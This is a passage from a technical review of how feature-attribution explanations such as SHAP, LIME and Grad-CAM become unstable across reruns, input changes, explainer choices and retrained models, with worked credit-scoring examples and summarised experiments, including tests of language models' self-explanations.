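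The result follows almost entirely from the assumption, which is most likely to hold when two features are interchangeable. Suppose two agencies produce credit scores $A$ and $B$ that have the same distribution and predict repayment equally well. If a trained model computes $2A + B$, then swapping the features gives $A + 2B$, which has the same expected error but reverses the ranking of the two scores. A training procedure that treats both columns alike is equally likely to produce either model. A fixed ranking, whichever score it puts first, therefore agrees with at most half of the trained models, and with fewer than half if some models give the two scores equal importance.

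Correlation between $A$ and $B$ does not by itself rule out a reliable fixed ranking. If $B$ were a noisy copy of $A$, nearly every good model might rely more on $A$, and a fixed ranking that put $A$ first would be right nearly every time.

Taken literally, the definition of faithfulness already requires a strict order whenever a model's scores differ. A tie would then be unfaithful, and completeness would add nothing to the theorem. The three-way conflict is real if "faithful" means only that the ranking never reverses the model's order. Caraker and colleagues effectively use this weaker meaning when they recommend ties.

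Their method for producing ties is DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). The user trains perhaps 25 models with different random seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP score in each model, and averages those scores across the models. The deployed model and its predictions do not change.

In the credit example, suppose each model gives one agency's score an importance of 2 and the other an importance of 1. With 25 models, the closest possible split is 13 to 12, which gives averages of 1.52 and 1.48, so the user needs a rule for when to call them a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error and treat the pair as unstable if the ratio is below 1.96. Here the difference is 0.04 and its standard error is about 0.2, so the ratio is about 0.2 and the user reports a tie.

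Averaging can also settle an order when there is a real but small difference. In tests on synthetic data, pairs of correlated features changed places in 16% to 19% of comparisons between single models, but in only 3% to 4% with 25-model averages. Some pairs need many more models. To keep such reversals to 5%, the number required is about

$$M \approx 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference in average importance and $\sigma$ is how much that difference varies from one model to the next. For two measurements of tumour size in a breast cancer dataset, $\Delta/\sigma$ was about 0.15, so the formula gives roughly 120 models. With 25, the pair still changed places almost 30% of the time.

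Unlike an ordinary SHAP score, DASH describes which features models of this kind tend to use. If the lender deployed the model $2A + B$, that model relies more on $A$, and reporting a tie would hide this from an applicant or an engineer. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting its own scores with a warning about instability.

They also claim that every method falls into one of two families: those that are faithful to one model but unstable, and those that average across models and produce ties. The claim covers only methods that turn scores into a single definite ranking. It leaves out methods that give confidence intervals, probabilities or sets of rankings, which may suit some users better.

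The theorem concerns the order of features by importance, not the size of the differences between them, so it can hold even when those differences are too small to matter much. A random forest averages many independently trained trees, and as the number of trees grows, interchangeable features become nearly equal in importance. Their order can still flip, but this should make little practical difference. Lasso, a method for fitting linear models, is at the other extreme because it tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and give the rest zero importance.

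Finally, a lender can avoid the theorem's conclusion by using a training procedure that has no randomness or always favors agency $A$. The explanation is then the same every time, but only by convention.

### The same score can come from opposite behaviour

Very different models can have the same scores, even when each model has exactly one set. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study what a user can infer from a score about the effect of changing a feature. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Here, a method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline set of cases. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

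In this example, two models use only income, measured in tens of thousands of pounds. Half of the baseline applicants have an income of 3 and half have an income of 7. Both models are linear between the points in the table.

| Income | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Output of model 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Both models output 0.5 for an applicant with an income of 5, and both have a baseline average of 0.2. By linearity and completeness, income must get a score of 0.3 under both models. But earning slightly more would help her under model 1 and hurt her under model 2.

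The general proof follows the same plan. Whichever two ways you choose for the model to behave near the applicant, you can then change its outputs farther away until the baseline average produces the score you want. This requires a baseline with at least some cases outside the neighbourhood, and a class of models flexible enough to allow these changes, such as ordinary neural networks of moderate size.

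Suppose a user sees the score of 0.3 and guesses "model 1" with probability $p$. She is right with probability $p$ if the model is model 1 and $1-p$ if it is model 2, so the two probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she guessed without seeing the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading the scores can guarantee a higher total.

This is a worst-case result, and real training might not produce such models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used each explanation method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance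 on images.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, where these methods recover the behaviour correctly. Gradients are also reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs, but this can take many runs. In one example with ten features and a limit on how steep the model can be, a test that detects over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms takes roughly 20,000 runs.

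*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result, which requires only one group of correlated features and very simple functions. To avoid the problem, it scores groups of features instead of single ones. In the earlier two-feature example, the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to 0.5 whether we fill in missing features independently or conditionally, so people who disagree about how to divide the credit can still agree on the total.

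### Stable explanations and useful advice

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that for any reasonable measure of what a person wants, there is a continuous model for which no explanation method can both provide recourse and be robust. An explanation provides recourse if a person who moves in the direction it indicates can get the result she wants within the distance she is able to move. It is robust, meaning stable under small changes of input, if it changes continuously with the input.

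The parabola $f(x) = x^2$ shows why. Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move $x$ by at most 2. Moving right works if $(x+2)^2 - x^2 \ge 1$, which means $x \ge -0.75$. By symmetry, moving left works if $x \le 0.75$. Below −0.75 only a move to the left works, so the explanation must be negative, and above 0.75 it must be positive. A continuous explanation must therefore be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though the user could succeed by moving either way.

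They give a practical version in which a website rejects profile photos with too little contrast between person and background. The model squares the difference in average brightness, so when person and background are equally bright, making the background either lighter or darker would help. For one rejected photo, gradients, SHAP and LIME all produced flat maps that didn't show the user what to change.

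The theorem guarantees only that some problematic model exists, but Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most non-trivial models. It arises whenever some people need to move one way and their neighbours the other. If the purpose is recourse, they would give up robustness first.

They also prove a positive result, the closest here to a proof that uniqueness brings stability. Suppose the model is continuous and the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside the set. Then every rejected person has exactly one closest counterfactual, and it changes continuously with the person's input.

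The earlier lender, who accepted an income of at least 50 or a debt of at most 10, fails this condition. If the lender required both, the accepted set would be convex. The applicants with an income of 45 and debts of 15.1 and 14.9 would then need changes of (5, −5.1) and (5, −4.9). These changes are 0.2 apart, as are the applicants, so the ratio of change in explanation to change in input would fall from about 35 to 1.

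Under the original rule, each of these applicants also had only one closest counterfactual. The instability came from the point between them, a debt of 15, where the two options tie. Uniqueness guarantees stability only if it holds for every possible applicant, including those not in the data. A randomly chosen applicant will almost never sit exactly on a tie, but many applicants may be close to one and have neighbours who get quite different advice.

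Few useful models have a convex accepted set, so Fokkema and colleagues also suggest giving people a set of options. The lender could give both applicants nearly the same two options, raising their income to 50 or cutting their debt to 10. The set could still change suddenly at the limit of what people can manage. If nobody can cut their debt by more than £5,000, the applicant who owes £14,900 keeps the second option but the one who owes £15,100 loses it.

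## Experiments that explain one fixed model repeatedly

The theorems show when explanations must be unstable, but not how often real explanations are unstable. Experimenters can measure this by training one model, then explaining its outputs many times without changing the model.

### Running the same explainer again

The simplest design reruns one explainer on the same model and input to see whether the explanation changes. Few authors explicitly consider this kind of stability, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations.

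Hwang and colleagues tested SHAP on four datasets and five types of model, from decision trees to neural networks. They ran it five times on every test case, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare.

SHAP software samples the background rows that stand in for absent features. When there are many features, it also samples which subsets of them to try. Suppose high savings add 0.40 to a model's output, whatever the other features are, and half of all past applicants have high savings. An applicant with high savings should then get a savings score of 0.20. If 45 of 100 sampled rows happen to have high savings, her score is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22. If the next run draws 55 such rows, her score is 0.18. Draws this far from 50 are common. If income scores 0.20 in both runs, savings ranks above income in the first run and below it in the second.

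The table gives results for one of the neural networks, with 100 randomly drawn background rows. The percentages are shares of all pairs of runs.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Top feature differs | Set of top three differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | — | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

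In Give Me Some Credit, a dataset on serious late payment, the five runs disagreed on the top feature for about two thirds of the people tested. Hwang and colleagues suspect that many features have small, similar scores, so a little noise can reorder them. Compress Then Explain, a more careful way of choosing background rows, reduced the 42.9% to 32.0% but did not help on the two smallest datasets.

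Using more rows helps. The top three in Give Me Some Credit differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 rows and in 19% with 1,600. But even with 100 rows, a single run over the 9,000 test cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

On the diabetes data, the software could try all 256 subsets of features, and using every training row as background almost eliminated the disagreement. On German Credit, it tried 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets. The top three features for the neural networks still differed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons there, even with every training row as background, so sampling the subsets also contributes to the disagreement.

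The usual measure of change would have missed most of this. Hwang and colleagues calculated the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between each pair of score lists and compared it with a benchmark for scores divided among the features at random. With 100 background rows, the share of pairs above the benchmark rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. If two features score 0.051 and 0.049 in one run and 0.049 and 0.051 in the next, the lists are only 0.003 apart, but a different feature comes first. The swap hardly matters to a user who sees the scores, but an applicant who receives only a ranked list of reasons cannot know that the two scores were nearly equal.

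Alice, the applicant whose two explanations had no top-three feature in common, is an extreme case. Over five runs, no feature reached her top three more than three times, and her existing credit lines ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs. The model assigned a 94% probability to Alice being a bad risk, so even a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions were sometimes less stable than those of uncertain ones.

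### Asking a language model to explain itself again

Language models can explain their own answers, and these explanations can also vary when the same question is repeated. One cause is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. *LIFT* (2025) examined a language model fine-tuned to predict risky truck driving and compared its feature-importance rankings over ten repeated tests. At a temperature of 1.0, the results for some variables overlapped so much that their order was unstable. The rankings became steadier as the temperature fell to 0.01.

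The format of an explanation also affects its stability. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) had language models choose a financial advisor for a client or rate how risky a user's prompt was, and rank the three features that had most influenced each answer. A measure of how unstable the rankings were across repeated queries fell from 0.929 to 0.235 for advisors and from 0.858 to 0.240 for prompts when the models had to choose features from a fixed list instead of naming them in their own words. Some of this fall probably reflects wording, since a model that writes "wealth" one time and "net worth" the next may mean the same thing.

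Asking for an explanation can also affect the answer. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) repeatedly asked models what probability various words express. Asking for an explanation made the answers for "very unlikely" less variable, but in several models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, it made the answers for "possible" much more variable. The explanations revealed incompatible readings of the same instruction. In several trials, one model estimated the probability that the prompt itself was naturally occurring language. Language models are therefore harder to test than SHAP, since an explanation may change only because the answer did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the same problem for tests of faithfulness.

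Other experiments change the prompt instead of repeating it. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three language models whether pairs of records, such as two product listings, described the same thing. Across ten datasets, the models' explanations often changed with the prompt style, such as when the prompt included worked examples. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) had four models rate how aversive they found their situation. Their ratings fell after they used a tool that had changed nothing. Claude Opus 4.5's average rating, for instance, dropped from 4.00 to 2.55.

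### Changing the input slightly

An explanation may change with the input only because the model does. Agarwal and colleagues try to allow for this by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output. They call the result relative output stability, although higher values mean less stability:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{e(x) - e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|h(x) - h(x')\|,\ \epsilon\big)}$$

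As before, $e(x)$ is the list of feature scores, and $h(x)$ is the model's numerical output before it picks a class. The maximum covers nearby inputs $x'$ that the model puts in the same class as $x$, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Suppose a tiny change in an applicant's income changes her explanation by 50%. If the model's output changes by only 0.01, the ratio of explanation change to output change is 0.5/0.01 = 50, and the instability probably comes from the explainer. If the output changes by 1, the ratio is 0.5, and the explainer may just be reflecting an unstable model. The Lipschitz measure would be the same in both cases because it divides by the change in input.

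Agarwal and colleagues also propose relative input stability, which divides by the percentage change in the input. This avoids the earlier problem with units, because a 1% rise in income is the same in pounds or thousands of pounds. But percentages exaggerate changes in tiny scores. A feature whose score goes from 0.001 to 0.003 has changed by 200%, even if it never mattered.

Dividing by the change in output can also give a good explainer a bad score. The lender described earlier refused two applicants, with debts of £15,100 and £14,900. The closest counterfactual correctly switched from income to debt while the output stayed the same, so the ratio would be enormous. For such cases, Agarwal and colleagues offer a third measure, relative representation stability, which divides by the change in a network's internal activity. This can account for the network reaching the same output in a different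 way, but the tester needs access to the model's internals.

The experiments tested six explainers and a control that assigned scores at random. The three datasets were German Credit, records of 18,876 US defendants, and census records of 48,842 people. For each dataset and model, the experiments used 100 test cases and 50 slightly altered copies of each. No explainer was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the output and representation measures, beating the others by 12.7% on average. This is partly expected, because SmoothGrad averages a model's gradients over many noisy copies of the input.

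The choice of denominator can change which explainer looks most stable. *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection* (2024) applied the measures to networks that detect cerebral palsy, comparing CAM and Grad-CAM, which score parts of the input using a network's internal activity. Grad-CAM was more stable on one version of the input measure, and CAM was more stable on another version and on the representation measure.

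A newer benchmark, *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026), uses changes that cameras and software really make. It rotates, shifts, brightens, compresses or adds noise to about 70,000 images. It compares explanations only when the predicted class stays the same, which matters because under some conditions the class changed in up to 99% of cases. The model's behaviour can still change within the remaining cases. Its confidence might drop from 95% to 40% while its top class stays the same, and the benchmark does not adjust for that.

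Their overall score averages three measures of similarity, with 1 meaning identical explanations. On the ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.72, Integrated Gradients 0.46 and LIME 0.33. On the separate measures, Grad-CAM scored 0.97 for preserving the ranking of pixels but only 0.31 for overlap among the 100 highest-scoring values. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its maps are so coarse, at 7 by 7 cells for some networks, that they smooth over small changes. When an image is rotated, a faithful map should rotate with the object, but the benchmark compares maps position by position, so it counts this movement as instability.

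### Switching to another explainer

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often run into disagreements between the methods. The 84% is a share of the people interviewed, so it doesn't measure how often explanations disagree.

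The data scientists judged disagreement mainly by which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. Some also checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. All but one thought the scores themselves were not comparable across methods.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two explainers score five features of a loan applicant. Both rank income first, debt second and age last. The first puts repayment history third and savings fourth, and the second reverses them. They also disagree about whether her debt counted for or against her. Using the top four features for the first four measures gives:

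| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top four that appear in both lists | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both, in the same position | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both, with the same sign | 0.75 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both, with the same position and sign | 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two full rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.90 |
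| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all ten pairs of features that both lists put in the same order | 0.90 |

They then compared six explainers. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP. The other four were based on gradients: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. One dataset held records of 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The others were German Credit, the AG News collection of news sentences and the ImageNet photographs. They trained logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree model on the defendant and credit data, and used one neural network each for text and images.

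For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations on several defendants, meaning that they ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Random sampling can explain little of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably. For COMPAS, they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets of the seven features.

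The pattern of disagreement suggests a better explanation, which is that the methods answer different questions. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. In a linear model with a weight of 2 on a feature whose value is 0, the gradient is correctly 2, because changing the feature would change the output, and Gradient×Input is correctly 0, because the feature currently adds nothing.

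Explainers disagreed more on text, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 among the top 11 words. On images, agreement depended on the size of the pieces being scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of each picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, how they would choose. Each saw five pairs of conflicting or partly conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant on whom the two rankings agreed most, yet in 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

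When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and Gradient×Input in only 7.0%. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was. Another 32% were that one explanation matched their intuition better, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness. A further 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data better.

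Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no way of resolving the disagreements, and only two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the interviews, in which practitioners noticed disagreement and had no accepted way to resolve it.

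### Which network has the stable explanations?

A different choice of method can also reverse a comparison between models. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including pneumonia and tuberculosis. They saved each network at two points in its training and measured how much its explanation maps from those points overlapped. Unlike a rerun on a fixed model, this comparison includes changes in the network itself. But they applied two explanation methods to the same saved networks, so any difference in the rankings must come from the methods.

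They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both points. An overlap of 1 means that the highlighted regions were identical.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The top two networks change places, while ResNet50V2 comes last either way. Part of the reversal depends on how Elangovan and Ting averaged the results. They gave more weight to rare conditions, so tuberculosis, with 4.2% of the test images, received more than half the total weight. Without the weighting, InceptionV3 led DenseNet201 by only 0.019 under LayerCAM, a difference they class as negligible, while DenseNet201 led clearly under Grad-CAM++, by 0.127.

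InceptionV3's steadier maps under LayerCAM may not be a strength. The network's F1 score, a measure of classification performance, rose from 0.767 to 0.965 between the two points, far more than the other networks' scores. Such a large improvement may mean that the image features it relies on changed, in which case a faithful map would have to change too.

Elangovan and Ting want researchers to test stability with at least two explanation methods, or limit their claims to the one they used. They also want makers of medical devices to tell regulators which method they use. Otherwise a hospital could switch methods without changing the network and get explanations that no regulator had assessed.

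### Checking explanations against the model's behaviour

Experiments that use repeated runs, perturbations or different explainers compare explanations only with each other. If two explainers give conflicting answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, but a tester can't tell which from the conflict alone. Both may be wrong even when they agree. SHAP is a partial exception, because a tester can check how close each run comes to the exact scores for the chosen background data.

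One way to test whether an explanation is right is to compare it with what the model does when its inputs change. Pawar and colleagues did this for eight language models at a temperature of 0. In the advisor task, they replaced one feature of a client at a time with a very different value and measured the share of trials in which the model chose another advisor. They call this share the feature's necessity. Its rank correlation with the models' stated order of importance averaged only 0.35 in the advisor task and 0.43 in the prompt-rating task.

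In 57.6% of the advisor explanations, the model left out a feature that had a greater effect than at least one of the three it named. This figure may overstate the problem, because each client had 15 unnamed features and each test consisted of only three trials, so chance alone would produce some of these cases. Still, the fixed list of names made the explanations much more repeatable without making them reliably correct.

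Self-explanations can still contain information about a model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, in all five model families tested, a model's self-explanations helped other models predict its behavior more than a different model's explanations of the same answers did. Teofili and colleagues found that post-hoc explainers were considerably more trustworthy than self-explanations at the task of matching records, but post-hoc explainers need many calls to the language model for each explanation.

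The results of behavioural tests also depend on the choice of measure and replacement value. Pawar and colleagues also measured sufficiency, which is how often the answer stays the same when the model sees one feature and the others are hidden. In the advisor task, the correlation between the necessity and sufficiency rankings of the named features was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. When the researchers replaced a model's top-ranked risky passage with a contrasting one, the risk rating changed in about 71% of trials. When they used a different passage of the same kind, it changed in 31%, about the same as for the passages ranked second and third.

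## Experiments that compare equally accurate models

Lenders and hospitals retrain their models. Even an explainer that is perfectly stable on a fixed model can give people different reasons after retraining, because it explains whichever model is in use.

Suppose a lender estimates the risk of default from an applicant's number of credit lines, $L$, and her total credit limit, $T$. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average applicant, and they nearly always rise and fall together. In January the model computes $1.5L - 0.5T$. In March, after retraining, it computes $-0.5L + 1.5T$. Both versions give an applicant with $L = T = 1$ a risk of 1, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.8. Her SHAP scores are 1.5 for credit lines and −0.5 for credit limit in January, and the reverse in March. These scores are correct for each version, yet they lead the lender to tell her in January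 that her credit lines counted against her and in March that they counted in her favour.

To find out how often this happens, experimenters train many models on the same data and keep those with nearly equal accuracy. They then use the same method to explain each model's predictions on the same cases, and compare the explanations.

### Credit and insurance models

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, ran this experiment on two credit datasets and one of car insurance claims. For each dataset, they trained logistic regression models and two kinds of neural network. They tried 408 combinations of model type and settings with three random seeds each, which gave 1,224 models. They ranked the models by AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen good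 one, and kept the top 3%, or 36 models. They also trained the best combination 100 times on identical data, changing only the seed.

They then computed SHAP scores for 1,000 people who were not in the training data. They used the same random samples for every model, so two models that computed the same function would have had identical explanations.

Brunet and colleagues count a disagreement when two explanations have different top features, or the same ones with different signs. They count a contradiction when a feature in the top group of either explanation switches sign between the two. Suppose one model's scores are 0.6 for debt, −0.5 for income, 0.2 for age and −0.1 for savings, and another's are 0.5, −0.4, 0.1 and −0.3. The top three features differ because savings replaces age, but no feature switches sign. If the second model's score for age were −0.1, there would also be a contradiction.

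The table gives the chance that a person would see each problem in her top three features if the lender switched from one good model to another.

| Dataset | Disagreement, any top model | Disagreement, new seed only | Contradiction, any top model | Contradiction, new seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 79.4% | 51.1% | 36.5% | 2.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 59.9% | 35.6% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
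| Safe Driver (insurance) | 76.6% | 43.4% | 13.0% | 0.2% |

A new seed often changes which features are on the list, but it rarely reverses the sign of a feature's score. Reversals are much more common when the type of model and its settings can also change. Among the top five features on UCI Credit Card, the chance of a reversal was 54.9% across the top models and 9.3% when only the seed changed. Reversals are also more common in longer lists. Some are probably minor, since a feature counts as reversed even if it was important in one model and its score in the other was just across zero.

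Most of the people whose reasons changed would have received the same decision from either model. When the lender accepted half the applicants, two good models made different decisions for 4.35% to 12.7% of all applicants, depending on the dataset and the set of models.

A lender could not reliably identify the people affected by looking for those whose predicted risk varies from model to model on two of the datasets, where the rank correlation between agreement in explanations and uncertainty in predictions was between −0.17 and 0.23. On Give Me Some Credit it was −0.34 to −0.58, so uncertain predictions tended to have less consistent explanations there.

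### Do explanations form separate groups?

These averages don't show whether explanations vary slightly around one account or fall into several distinct groups. *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2026) tests this by training the same kind of model repeatedly and looking for clusters in the models' explanations.

Each trained model gets one list of SHAP scores, averaged over test cases whose predicted probability is close to 50%. The program scales every list to the same overall magnitude, so that only the relative scores matter, and tries dividing the lists into two or more clusters. It accepts a division only if the silhouette score is high enough, and reports a single cluster if no division passes. The silhouette score compares how close each list is to its own cluster with how close it is to the nearest other cluster, and ranges up to 1 for perfect separation.

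Bensmail trained 200 neural networks for each of five splits of the Adult Income dataset, about 32,000 census records, to predict who earned over $50,000. In every split, the networks' explanations formed two clusters, although accuracy stayed close to its average of about 85%. The smaller cluster held roughly a third to two fifths of the networks. Income from capital gains had a strongly negative average explanation score in one cluster and a weakly negative one in the other. For one person, a network from each cluster gave nearly identical probabilities of about 50%, but their explanation scores clearly differed.

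Networks of the same design, trained on 569 breast cancer records, produced only one cluster. So neural networks do not always have several competing explanations, and a larger dataset does not guarantee that there will be only one explanation.

The two clusters on Adult Income are only moderately distinct, with silhouette scores between 0.41 and 0.57. Averaging positive and negative scores can also hide the effect of a feature that raises the risk for some people and lowers it for others. The results may not hold for typical cases, because cases near 50% are those where a decision could most easily go either way.

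Still, if explanations do form separate groups, their average may not describe any of the models. Bensmail calls such an average a "ghost explanation".

### The words that matter to a language model

Training randomness also changes explanations of text classifiers. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) trained 200 copies of CamemBERT, a French language model, to tell news reports from opinion pieces, varying only the random seed. They kept the 100 most accurate copies, the best and worst of which did not differ significantly in accuracy, and compared explanations only for texts that all 100 classified alike. Their explanation method works backwards through the network's layers, dividing the output among the words.

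They measured stability by how well each model's word scores correlated with the average over other models. An earlier measure, the signal-to-noise ratio, can miss changes in which words matter. Suppose two models give a four-word text scores of (2, 2, 4, 4) and (0, 0, 2, 2). Both score the last two words highest. If the scores are instead (2, 0, 4, 2) and (0, 2, 2, 4), the third word scores highest in one model and the fourth in the other. Each word has the same average score and spread in both examples, and therefore the same signal-to-noise ratio. But each model's correlation with the average of the two is 1 in the first example and about 0.71 in the second.

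The results depended on how much of the network Bogaert and colleagues trained. In one version they trained only the final layer, which picks the class, and in the other they adjusted the whole network. For one 51-word text, they listed the seven highest-scoring words in each explanation. Together, the lists contained only 10 different words for the 100 models where only the final layer was trained, but most of the words in the text for the models where the whole network was adjusted.

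This is unsurprising, since the models in the first group share nearly all their weights. Their agreement is weak evidence that those 10 words are the important ones, because a different pretrained network might consistently yield others.

A follow-up by Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, found that the effect of the seed also depends on what the model has to learn. The task had the largest effect on how much explanations varied, the choice of classes had a medium effect, and the grammatical context of the words had the smallest.

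### How the choice of models affects disagreement

All these results depend on which models the experimenters count as equally good. Brunet and colleagues work out the effect of the error margin exactly for ridge regression, a linear model trained with a penalty on large weights. If the features are independent, the models within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss have weights for feature $k$ that cover an interval of width

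$$2\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{m_k + \alpha}}$$

centred on the best weight. Here $m_k$ is the average squared value of the feature and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty.

For a feature with $m_k = 1$, a best weight of 0.08 and a negligible penalty, a margin of 0.01 allows any weight from −0.02 to 0.18, so the feature can raise risk in one acceptable model and lower it in another. With a margin of 0.0025, the range is 0.03 to 0.13, so the feature's effect has the same direction in every acceptable model.

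Correlated features widen the range. If the feature has a correlation of 0.99 with another, the range is about seven times as wide. This is why the lender's two models can both be acceptable. If the best weights for credit lines and credit limit are 0.5 each, and their correlation is 0.99, a margin of 0.02 is enough to include both $1.5L - 0.5T$ and $-0.5L + 1.5T$.

The experiments set their margins less directly. When experimenters keep the top 3% of models, the margin depends on which other models they trained. If they use a significance test instead, it depends on the number of test cases. Under the formula that Bogaert and colleagues use, two models with accuracies near 90% can differ by almost two percentage points on 1,000 test texts and still count as equivalent. With 100 texts, they could differ by almost six points.

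*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on sets of good models and notes that most studies define the set by loss alone. It proposes requiring similar performance on several measures, which could include fairness or robustness. Adding requirements can only remove models from the set, but the remaining models won't necessarily agree more on average.

The type of model matters as well. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP explanations on 24 datasets, using only cases that all the models classified alike. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' explanations was below 0.5. A further experiment added neural networks and more linear models:

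| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement between model types to interactions. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score depends only on that feature's own value, but in a tree model the effect of education can depend on experience, so education's score can depend on both. On Adult Income, XGBoost, a tree method, mostly relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might flag the logistic regression and pass XGBoost, even for people whom both models classified alike.

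But the type of model probably explains less of the gap than Thackshanaramana claims. In the main experiment, average accuracy was 79.2% for logistic regression and 82.7% for XGBoost, so the two would not count as equally accurate under a margin of one percentage point. The study also used an exact version of SHAP for trees and a sampling version for logistic regression, which may account for some of the disagreement. With LIME on five datasets, the gap in correlation between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs was 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP. Thackshanaramana suggests that LIME hides differences between models because it fits a linear model to all of them, which may also be true.

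The study's strongest evidence is a test in which XGBoost models trained with different seeds had identical explanations, while the explanations for XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of only 0.369. However, XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings, so the different seeds probably produced the same model, and the test is weak evidence about the effect of retraining. For neural networks, which vary with the seed, retraining the same type of model caused nearly as much disagreement between explanations as switching to another type.

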